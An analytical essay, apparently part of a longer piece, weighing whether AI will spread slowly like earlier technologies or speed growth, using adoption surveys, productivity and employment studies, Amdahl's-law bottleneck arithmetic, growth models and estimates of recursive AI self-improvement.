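Firms have adopted AI more slowly than their workers. Esposito and Zhang report that 3.7 percent of American employers told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they used AI to produce goods or services, and 10 percent did in October 2025. The next month the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share was 17 percent. Most of that jump must be due to the new wording. By October 2026 the share had reached 24 percent. Whether adoption is accelerating depends on how growth is measured. The share rose by about a quarter of a percentage point a month under the old question and by nearly two-thirds of a point under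 the new one, but its proportional growth slowed from about 60 percent a year to about 45 percent.

Other surveys give much higher shares. Klement's *High hopes* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which 69 percent said their companies used AI. The Census Bureau counts every employer equally, and most employers are small.

A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study, reported by CIO Dive, found that about 95 percent of discussions of AI and productivity on earnings calls concerned future gains, compared with about 75 percent of productivity discussions that didn't involve AI.

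### From hours of use to productivity

In August 2024 Bick and colleagues estimated from a survey of American workers that generative AI was assisting between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of all work hours. The median gain in five randomised studies was 25 percent more output per hour on the tasks tested. Multiplying the two gives the effect on output per hour across the economy:

0.5% × 0.25 = 0.125%, and 3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%.

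They warned that results from small studies might not carry over to ordinary work. (A worker who produces 25 percent more per hour finishes a given task in a fifth less time, so this is a more modest claim than saving a quarter of the hours.)

Their survey has continued every quarter. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* puts the assisted share at 5.3 percent in August 2026, which gives a productivity effect of 1.3 percent. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts it at 6.3 percent for the second quarter, which gives an effect of 1.6 percent. The drop from 6.3 to 5.3 percent probably reflects sampling or a change of measure, since the tracker gives two figures for the share of workers who use AI, 40.5 percent and about 44 percent. Comparing either assisted share with the 2024 range would exaggerate the growth, because the researchers later changed the order of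 their questions and revised the early results. On the FRED Blog's figures, the assisted share rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in under two years.

Survey respondents who use AI also estimate how many extra hours they would have needed the previous week to do the same work without it, so the figure for time saved doesn't have to come from experiments. Averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI, the time saved was 1.4 percent of work hours in November 2024. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) converts this into a productivity gain of 1.1 percent, using a model of production that accounts for wages. Applying the same conversion to the 2.1 percent of hours saved in August 2026 gives a gain of about 1.65 percent.

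| Method | Data | Productivity effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hours assisted × 25% | August 2024 | 0.125–0.875% |
| Hours assisted × 25% | Second quarter of 2026 | 1.6% |
| Hours assisted × 25% | August 2026 | 1.3% |
| Workers' own estimates of time saved | November 2024 | 1.1% |
| Workers' own estimates of time saved | August 2026 | about 1.65% |

Workers' own estimates imply that AI has been adding about 0.3 percentage points to annual American productivity growth. The European Central Bank's estimate for the euro area is similar, at 0.35 points (Cyprus Mail, *AI use at work doubles in two years, ECB survey finds*, 2026). The American productivity boom of 1995 to 2004 added about 1.4 points a year.

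Europeans report saving more time. In the bank's survey, 52 percent of workers used AI in 2026, twice the share in 2024, and the median user saved three hours a week, or 7.7 percent of working time. Since 48.8 percent of all workers both used AI and saved time with it, the bank's economists put the overall saving at about 3.8 percent of working hours. A few people reported very large savings, so using the mean instead of the median would give a higher figure.

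All of these figures depend on people's guesses about their own work, and saved time raises productivity only if they use it to produce more. The St. Louis Fed's economists note that workers whose employers don't know they use AI may take the time off. The executives in Klement's summary reported a much smaller productivity gain from AI, about 0.3 percent over three years, though they expected 1.4 percent over the next three. Workers may be overestimating the time they save, or managers may be unaware of it.

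The time workers save with generative AI has grown little in recent quarters. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming report that workers saved 1.4 percent of hours at the end of 2024, 2.0 percent a year later, and 2.2 percent in both the first and second quarters of 2026. The tracker's August figure is slightly lower. Models improved considerably in those months, so the lack of growth fits well with the view that AI is in the same class as earlier technologies.

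But the highest answer a respondent can give is "more than 4 additional hours", so a programmer whose saving grows from five hours a week to fifteen doesn't change the average. In the European survey, people who use AI to write or debug code, about 8 percent of workers, saved almost eight hours a week. An agent that works overnight on its own also may not take up any of its user's hours. The series is a good measure of whether ordinary workers are using AI more, but a poor measure of deep change among the heaviest users, where people who think AI is a different class of technology would expect such change to begin.

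### Risky uses and bold users

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that AI spreads slowly concerns decisions in which errors can seriously harm people. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their future, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or a child will suffer maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, usually a regression on a small set of facts. None used the kind of neural network behind language models. In passages quoted by the AI Futures Project, they attribute the lag largely to safety, because it is hard to test a complex model for every situation in which it will be used. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the hospital records company Epic. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds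 of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

This is an odd example of slow diffusion, because hundreds of American hospitals already had the tool when researchers at the University of Michigan published those results in 2021. The episode gives hospitals a good reason to be careful, but it also shows that many had not been. Courts may also stick to old-fashioned regressions because they lose very little accuracy by doing so. In a 2020 study, 160 teams tried to predict how children's lives would turn out from thousands of facts about their families, and the best machine-learning models did only slightly better than a regression that used four.

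The AI Futures Project thinks these examples belong to an earlier kind of AI. Before a hospital could use a sepsis predictor, its managers had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train the staff, whereas a doctor can now type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether anything is missing. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. It also argues that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads. It gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in July 2025. xAI took Grok down briefly, and millions of people then resumed asking it factual questions.

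*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) has better data on what people use AI for. The researchers showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, then asked which they performed and which they regularly used AI for. Only 4.2 percent of those who evaluate patients' conditions or treatments regularly used AI to do it, and 4.9 percent of those who prescribe treatments. The researchers' regression predicted 18 and 26 percent, based on what AI could technically help with. These low figures show that the 76 percent overstates how far AI has entered clinical work. Both results can be true, since a doctor may have consulted ChatGPT about a case without doing so regularly, and nurses and others also evaluate patients. By contrast, half of those who do legal research use AI for it.

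Differences in AI use between occupations partly support both camps. About 80 percent of chief executives use AI at work, compared with 8 percent of receptionists, although the regression predicted slightly higher use among receptionists. Construction equipment operators use it three times as much as predicted. The New Republic's *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* reports that people in hands-on jobs use it to find out which tools they need or how best to make a repair. Bick and colleagues suggest that workers with more control over their own jobs adopt AI more easily, while rules about compliance and private data hold others back. So individuals do bypass institutions, but mostly where the institution had already left the decision to use AI up to them.

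Bold adopters can speed up everyone else's adoption only if others have to follow them. A law firm that uses AI to draft contracts at half the usual price puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. But a hospital that let AI prescribe drugs would break the law in most places, and a scandal there could make other hospitals more cautious. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel, 2026) argues that early users matter because they show others what is possible, but that most people wait until a tool is obviously useful.

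Narayanan and Kapoor reply that using a technology is different from reorganising around it. They point out that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted at most 3.5 percent of work hours. The AI Futures Project responds that time is a poor measure of importance, because the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. That is true, but Amazon changed shopping by spending two decades building warehouses and a delivery network, so the example fits the slow account of diffusion better than the fast one.

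Bick and colleagues call adoption in 2026 "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but no task is done with AI by more than 70 percent of the workers who perform it. Use may deepen with practice. Current users who had started at least six months earlier used AI for 0.4 more tasks than other current users, out of an average of 4.7 that workers perform. Workers who use AI for some tasks are also more likely to take it up for others, even after accounting for enthusiasts' tendency to adopt everything sooner. Employers could speed this up with training, but using AI for one more task in an unchanged job is similar to how factories attached electric motors to their old drive shafts.

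New firms can avoid that stage, much as growing industries built electric factories while their competitors kept their steam engines. Esposito and Zhang calculate that American firms founded in 1978 or later had 42 percent of payroll jobs by 1998. Computers were only part of the reason, since new firms are always replacing old ones, but twenty years is a useful indication of how long a technology takes to spread through new firms. They also cite studies estimating that the formation of new firms has risen by 10 to 20 percent in the industries where AI helps founders most. So far that growth appears in applications and registrations but not in jobs at new establishments.

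### How to tell fast diffusion from shallow use

Growth in the number of AI users would be weak evidence for either side, because both expect it. Total employment is only slightly better evidence. In Esposito and Zhang's simulations, an improvement in AI that spreads over seven years lowers paid hours by at most 0.23 percent, too small a drop to distinguish from no effect in payroll statistics.

Time saved would be a more useful measure of AI's spread if surveys removed the limit on the highest answer. To match the boom of 1995 to 2004, AI would have to add about 1.4 percentage points a year to productivity. At the St. Louis Fed's conversion rate, time saved would have to rise by about 1.8 percentage points a year, from 2 percent of work hours to nearly 4 percent in the first year. A rise of that size, with matching growth in output, would be strong evidence that AI is spreading fast. If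 the figure stayed near 2 percent through another year of better models, even with the limit removed, it would mean that most workers make only shallow use of AI and that something other than capability is limiting its use.

High-stakes work, where Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that slow diffusion would remain the norm, is a more direct test of their claim about safety. If the share of people who regularly use AI to evaluate patients rose from 4 percent to the predicted 18 percent within two or three years, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been wrong about one of their central examples. Profits would also be a useful test. If large companies keep expanding their use of AI agents but few can point to any effect on profit, they are probably adding AI to their existing ways of working.

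The most informative study would compare firms that have changed their jobs, prices and procedures around AI with similar firms that have only bought access to it. If AI follows David's history of electricity, the first group will pay for the change early and gain most of the benefit later. If the second group gained just as much, just as soon, electricity would be a poor guide to AI, because firms would have benefited without the kind of reorganisation that took factories decades.

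## Machines that do mental work: growth and its bottlenecks

People still had to do the thinking when they used electric motors, computers and the internet, so a firm that wanted more of it had to hire more people. The fourth premise of the different-class argument is that a general enough AI system could do that thinking instead. A company could then buy mental work as it buys machines, by paying for chips and electricity. Training another accountant takes years, but a company could run as many copies of an AI accountant as it could afford. This is the strongest economic reason for putting AI in a class of its own, and it applies even if AI is no cleverer than people, as long as it is good enough and cheaper.

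### Why growth could speed up

Economists often describe what an economy produces with the formula

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

In the production function Y = AK^αL^(1−α), Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and software), L is labour and A is the level of technology. In rich countries α is about one third, so if capital doubles and the number of workers stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 26 percent. Output grows more slowly than capital because there are no more people to use the extra machines. The next doubling costs twice as much and raises output by another 26 percent. Investment alone therefore can't sustain growth, which requires better technology.

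In "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out what happens if machines can do everything that workers do. Capital then supplies the labour too, and the formula becomes Y = AK. Doubling capital doubles output, and the extra output pays for more capital. If the economy invests a share *i* of its output each year and a share *d* of its capital wears out, it grows at the rate

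g = iA − d

If *i* is 25 percent, *d* is 5 percent and *A* is one third, which means that the capital stock is worth three years' output, growth is an unremarkable 3.3 percent a year. If technology improves until *A* has doubled, growth rises to 11.7 percent and stays there, and another doubling takes it to 28 percent. In the ordinary economy, the same improvements would make people richer, but growth would then return to its old rate. Steady technical progress therefore produces accelerating growth once capital can replace labour. If machines also did the research that raises *A*, growth would accelerate even faster.

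Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu add a historical argument in "Explosive Growth from AI Automation" (2023). For most of history, richer societies supported more people, and more people had more ideas, which made societies richer. That loop weakened when prosperous families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy could always build more AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks. They judged it plausible that AI able to replace labour broadly would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, but said high confidence in this was unwarranted.

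In 2025, Epoch AI built a simulation of the idea called GATE. In it, investment buys compute, better algorithms increase what that compute can achieve, and the resulting "effective compute" determines what share of tasks AI can do. Automation raises output, which pays for more compute. Users can change the assumptions. The most important one, the link between effective compute and the share of tasks AI can do, is also the hardest to check, because scaling laws predict an AI model's error in guessing text but not how much of the world's work it could do.

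### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

The formula Y = AK holds only if machines can do all the work. Aghion and his co-authors concluded that if machines can't, growth may depend on whatever is essential and hard to improve, however good machines become at everything else.

A small example shows why. Suppose a software project takes 90 days, 30 of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding instant and nothing else changes, the project takes 60 days, and the team can finish 1.5 times as many projects in a year. In general, if a share *s* of the work becomes instant and the rest is unchanged, output rises by a factor of at most

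1/(1 − s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. In the example, making coding ten times as fast multiplies output by 1.43, so further improvement in coding can add at most another 5 percent. If AI takes over half the work, output can at most double. The limit is 10-fold at 90 percent of the work and 100-fold at 99 percent. It disappears only when *s* reaches 1, because output per person stays finite as long as one necessary step needs a person's time.

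The formula supports the same-class view less than it first appears to. Raising *s* from 10 to 20 percent lifts the ceiling by an eighth, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent doubles it. Most of the gain from automation comes as *s* nears 100 percent, so modest effects so far are weak evidence that later effects will be modest too.

Narayanan uses software engineering as his main example of such bottlenecks, because AI is most capable there and faces few regulations. He told Persuasion that roughly a third of the job is deciding what to build, a third is writing and fixing the code, and a third is delivering it, which includes checking it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility when it fails. AI has shortened the time spent writing and fixing code. With *s* at one third, the ceiling is 1.5, as in the earlier example.

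The thirds are a rough guess. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (AI as Normal Technology, June 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor cite a review in which coding took from 9 to 61 percent of developers' time, depending on the study. Those shares would limit the overall speedup to 1.1 times and 2.6 times, respectively. The actual speedup may be smaller. Narayanan thinks the time spent on deciding and delivering has grown to fill the hours saved.

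The essay argues that better models will not shrink those two layers much. Once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor can use it to decide equally well, so people move on to harder decisions that still give their company an advantage. At the other end, law and professional norms can keep a person accountable for what a team delivers, even if AI can eventually check the work.

The argument about accountability is the stronger of the two. Competition gives companies a reason to look for decisions that set them apart, but it doesn't explain why people must make them. If AI also made the harder decisions better than people do, a company that left them to its staff would lose. Accountability can survive any improvement in AI because governments and customers choose whether to require it. But being accountable may take people very little time. A manager who approves a thousand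 releases without reading them is legally accountable for them but doesn't slow the work down.

### What happened when coding sped up

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared what the two produced afterwards. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

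| Measure | Output with AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The gain shrinks at every stage between writing code and releasing it. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful output, since AI may write ten lines where a person would write three, but the fall from 2.8 times as many commits to 1.3 times as many releases is stronger evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor cite these results in support of their argument, but they pair an eightfold rise in lines of code with the 30 percent rise in releases. The eightfold rise came from agents that work alongside a developer, which raised releases by only 20 percent.

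Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing attention. If the earlier stage's output became unlimited and human effort stayed fixed, a stage's output would rise by a factor of at most

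(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ−1))

where θ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when it receives 1 percent more from the stage before. If θ is one half, the ceiling is the cube root of 2, about 1.26. Amdahl's law gives 2 for a job that is half automated. The difference arises largely because Amdahl's law lets people spend the time they save on the remaining steps, while this model keeps their effort at each step as it was. A company that moves its programmers from writing code to reviewing it should therefore gain more than one that only buys them an AI tool.

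Shipped software also needs users. In data from four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but people's use of new apps in the three months after release has not increased. A growing share of the new apps had almost no users. Many of these may be bad, or good ones may take longer to attract users. Either way, people's limited time for trying apps is a bottleneck that coding tools do not remove. But the study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, and most software engineers work outside the software industry.

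In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told his engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the firm's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09, and the firm reached its target in the tenth month.

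Causes other than AI may explain part of that rise. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and adjusted for monthly changes that affected everyone, they estimated a gain of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave increases of around 15 percent, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero. These methods probably understate an effect that grows with practice. The developers don't seem to have split up their work to meet the target, since the typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

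The 1.46 figure does not confirm Narayanan's ceiling of 1.5, because a pull request is a written change that still has to pass through most of the delivery stage. The data on review are more telling. The firm produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in total with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent. Written comments from human reviewers also became rarer.

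So the firm raised *s*. It met a bottleneck in delivery and automated part of it within months, which Narayanan and Kapoor's account gives little reason to expect. The share of changes that the firm later had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to whether the code will be hard to maintain. Narayanan and Kapoor cite separate records that open-source developers chose to share. In those records, code that people accepted without supervising the AI introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. If such problems surface later, the firm will have postponed some delivery work rather than removed it.

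### Jobs in exposed occupations

Higher output per engineer need not mean fewer engineers. If each produces 1.5 times as much, firms need a third fewer when demand for software is unchanged, but the same number when customers also want 1.5 times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand to grow at least that fast, because people have so far found new uses for software whenever it became cheaper, whereas they can eat only so much food. But this protects engineers' jobs only while producing more software takes more of their time. In an economy where *s* had reached 1, machines would meet the extra demand.

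The number of software engineers in the United States is still rising. AI as Normal Technology summarises work by Federal Reserve economists, who estimate that AI has slowed this growth by about 3 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release. Their method leaves out the self-employed, so part of the slowdown may reflect engineers starting their own businesses.

Announced layoffs give a more dramatic impression. International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026) reports that American employers blamed AI for 121,401 planned job cuts in all industries from January to October, more than twice as many as in the whole of 2025. The monthly figure peaked at 38,579 in May and had fallen to 1,265 by October. Employers choose which reasons to give, and they may cite AI because it sounds better to investors than falling sales. New York State asks companies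 that file notice of mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026, more than a year after the question was added, only one company had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. But companies may also have reasons to understate AI's role on an official form, so neither count is a good measure of how many workers AI has replaced.

Payroll records are better evidence because they show whom firms employ. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment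 in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 percent in data to July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

Employment among young people fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed them. It fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people use it to help with tasks they still do themselves. This fits the bottleneck account well, because beginners do much of the routine work, while experienced staff do more of the deciding and checking.

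Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the study, adds that estimates which adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. Other research is mixed too. IT之家's *澳大利亚央行研究：AI 最先冲击年轻劳动者*, a Chinese report on a study by Australia's central bank, describes an analysis of 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and American unemployment data, which found that exposed occupations began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. A Danish study of 25,000 workers found no measurable change in pay or hours, although 64 percent of them used AI.

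The clearest case of a changed workforce is Anthropic, an AI company. People Matters' *Anthropic’s junior tech hires drop from 27% to 9%* describes the company's own report on its staff, in which junior people's share of new technical hires fell by two-thirds while the total number of technical hires rose. By August 2026 its AI agents were working six times as many hours as the employees who directed them. Anthropic is an extreme example because it has unusual access to AI and plenty of money to hire. Still, it was hiring more technical staff while using far more machine labour than human labour, as one would expect if people were still the bottleneck.

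### Work that has to wait for the world

Many kinds of mental work depend on information that arrives slowly. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, had to collect data on real roads, while AlphaZero generated its own by playing against itself.

The AI Futures Project thinks AI could eventually need as few examples as people do, or fewer. It extends that argument to social knowledge, asking how efficient ChatGPT would have to become to learn something useful about society from a few hundred million conversations a day.

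Better data efficiency would relax some limits much more than others. If a project needs *n* experiments in sequence and each takes *t* years, the project takes *nt* years. An AI system that learns more from each experiment lowers *n* but does little to reduce *t*. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, even if an AI system designs it. Researchers sometimes replace such trials with simulations or early signs in the blood, but they first have to check these substitutes against outcomes in real patients. ChatGPT's conversations are similarly limited as a source of social knowledge, because they record what people say under present policies, not what would happen under new ones.

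Mukunda's column in The Korea Times quotes a forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up requires that AI could remove at least 90 percent of the time biology now takes. That may be true in fields where most of the delay comes from choosing the wrong experiments or waiting for funds, but it is unlikely where researchers mostly have to wait for patients to age. Amodei raised the same issue in the essay containing the forecast, observing that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.

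Other work has to wait for construction. Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, accounted for 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, so even free and instant physics would have saved only 4 percent directly. It might have saved more indirectly, because the government paid for several ways of producing uranium and plutonium at the same time, not knowing which would work. But the government would still have had to build at least one enormous plant. An AI workforce, too, can grow only as fast as companies can build chip factories, data centres and power stations.

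### From two-thirds of a percent to 30 percent a year

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of several hundred. At the low end is "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He took 19.9 percent of tasks, weighted by their share of the economy, as exposed to AI. He assumed that businesses would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of doing them by 14.4 percent:

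0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.66%

That figure is the total rise in productivity over a decade. At the other end, economists usually call growth explosive if it reaches about 30 percent a year, which would multiply output nearly fourteenfold in ten years.

Several of Acemoglu's inputs look low in late 2026. The 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, which often requires a separate system for each task, and the cost savings came from experiments with early chatbots. American workers' own estimates of the time they save already imply a productivity gain of about 1.65 percent. That exceeds his ten-year forecast within three years, which is some reason to doubt the forecast, although the two measures are not identical and workers may exaggerate. Even so, doubling each of his three inputs would raise the forecast to only 5.3 percent over the decade.

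The share of work that AI takes over makes a larger difference. The table applies Amdahl's law to the whole economy and spreads the gain evenly over twenty years. The generous assumption is that people whose work disappears move to the remaining work and are equally productive there.

| Share of all work that becomes instant | Ceiling on output | Extra growth per year over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
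| 4.6% (Acemoglu's share) | 1.05× | 0.2% |
| One third | 1.5× | 2.0% |
| Half | 2× | 3.5% |
| 90% | 10× | 12% |
| 99% | 100× | 26% |
| 100% | None | No limit |

Automating half of all work over two decades, so that machines did it instantly, would add more than twice as much to annual growth as the American boom of 1995 to 2004 did, and people would surely call it a revolution. Explosive growth would still require automating more than 99 percent of work. Since much work is physical, AI couldn't reach that share without robots cheap and skilful enough to do nearly all of the physical work.

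The models also differ in how they treat the proceeds. Acemoglu's calculation treats AI as a cheaper way to do certain tasks, so each saving occurs once. Erdil and Besiroglu let the economy reinvest its output in more AI workers, and most of the growth in their model comes from that. Someone could accept all of Acemoglu's numbers for the AI of 2024 and still expect explosive growth from a system that could replace workers completely, since his formula doesn't cover such a system. The main question is therefore whether any essential work will continue to need people, and for how long, and economic theory can't answer it.

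### A longer record of growth

Economists who doubt that growth could reach 30 percent a year often point out that no new technology has moved growth in rich countries far from 2 or 3 percent for long. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed different precedents in "Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes" (2000). He combined estimates of world output over two million years and found that they fit well with three periods of roughly steady growth. Output doubled about every 225,000 years while people lived by hunting, about every 900 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years in the industrial era.

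Farming made growth about 250 times as fast, and industry made it another 60 times as fast. If a third change multiplied the rate by a similar factor, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson argues that machines able to replace human labour are the most likely cause of such a change, because labour is the input the present economy can't quickly increase.

Two changes are a tiny sample, and estimates of output before modern times are largely guesses based on population. Hanson said the pattern only weakly suggests a third. Most important technologies also changed the growth rate far less. Lipsey and his co-authors list 24 general-purpose technologies, including the domestication of plants and animals, the steam engine and the factory. Most of the others, including printing, the airplane and the internet, did not start a new growth period in Hanson's data. A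 forecaster who knew only that AI belonged on the list would give it a small chance of starting one.

Hanson's record is still evidence against the claim that history favours slow change. Growth of 3 percent a year would have seemed absurd to anyone extrapolating from the farming era, so two centuries of steady growth are a poor reason to rule out another acceleration. The amount of construction required is a stronger objection. For output to double in three months, the world would have to add as much productive capacity in one season as it had built up in all of history. That would be possible only if machines also dug the ore, poured the concrete and assembled one another.

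## AI that helps to build its successors

Machines that build better machines may arrive first in AI research, where most of the work happens on computers. In *Import AI 458*, the text of a May 2026 lecture, Jack Clark compares an AI system that could develop its own successor to a 3D printer that prints itself a finer print head without any outside technology. He says such technology "has never existed before" and thinks it could arrive within two years. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so his company has a stake in the prediction.

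Parts of his claim have precedents. Toolmakers in the early nineteenth century used lathes to cut the screws for better lathes, and they found ways to make parts more accurate than their own tools. For example, if a worker scrapes three metal plates against one another in turn, all three end up flatter than any of them was at the start. The RepRap, which Adrian Bowyer began designing at the University of Bath in 2005, is a partial version of Clark's printer. It prints many of the plastic parts for another RepRap, but its owner has to buy the motors, the electronics and the metal nozzle. Engineers have also designed chips on computers for decades. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

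In all these cases people did most of the inventing. A lathe cut the screw, but a person worked out how to improve the lathe. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, accept that such loops are old. They think AI may differ in how much it would contribute to the next generation. (They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.)

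Even fully automated AI research would not match Clark's printer, because it would still need chips and electricity from other industries. The comparison is easier to defend if it is limited to software, meaning the methods, code and data that make a model better on the same chips. A company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas factories take years to turn a better chip design into chips.

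### When progress would speed itself up

A technology can help improve itself without its progress accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that almost any technology has contributed to its own improvement in some way. They ask whether AI would keep speeding up its own progress if nobody added more people or compute, and they call such a speed-up self-sustaining acceleration.

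The answer depends largely on the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much useful work the same chips can do. If a company doubles its research staff, progress speeds up at first, then slows as the easier improvements run out. By the time the pace has dropped back to where it started, efficiency will have doubled *r* times.

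If AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. When *r* is above 1, the larger workforce achieves the next doubling in less time than the last, so the pace keeps rising. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer and progress gradually slows. At exactly 1, the pace stays the same.

Chan and colleagues use a formula from the economics of innovation:

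dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is software efficiency and E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress at a given moment, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and *r* is λ/β. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

Chan and colleagues take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, based on historical data gathered by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. With these values, *r* is about 1.4 and each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. The table compares this case with one in which λ is 0.7 and β is 1.

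| Months needed | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r ≈ 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second doubling | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Third doubling | 6.8 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Ninth doubling | 24 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| All nine doublings | 107 | 41 | 17 |

Nine doublings make software 512 times as efficient. They take about nine years if *r* is 0.7 and less than a year and a half if *r* is 1.4. By the end of the faster case, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

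The formula also implies infinite progress after 19 months, which is impossible. At some point *r* has to fall below 1, because software efficiency has a limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests there might be room for a 100,000-fold gain, or nearly 17 doublings. If progress were equally likely to stall at any point in those doublings, the average would be about eight, enough for the same chips to do several hundred times as much.

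### Experiments and training runs

This calculation includes researchers as the only input, but AI research also needs compute because researchers test most of their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its 2024 research compute for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other work that did not go directly into a product.

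Suppose research effort depends equally on researchers and on compute for experiments, so that it rises with the square root of each. Doubling the researchers alone then raises effort by only 41 percent. More generally, if *r* measures the return to doubling everything that goes into research, and researchers account for a share *s* of it, the condition for acceleration becomes

r × s > 1

With *r* at 1.4, *s* would have to be above 71 percent. If research required researchers and experiments in fixed proportions, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve nothing.

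Better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, which would help a great deal if small experiments were always informative enough. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do. Developers already use scaling laws to predict how large models will perform from small ones, but some improvements help mainly at large scale, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

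Some models currently take three months or more to train. The ninth doubling in the fast case takes about two weeks, so developers could not train a new model from scratch for each doubling. They would have to keep improving the same model, and nobody knows how far that can go.

### What research on chips says about r

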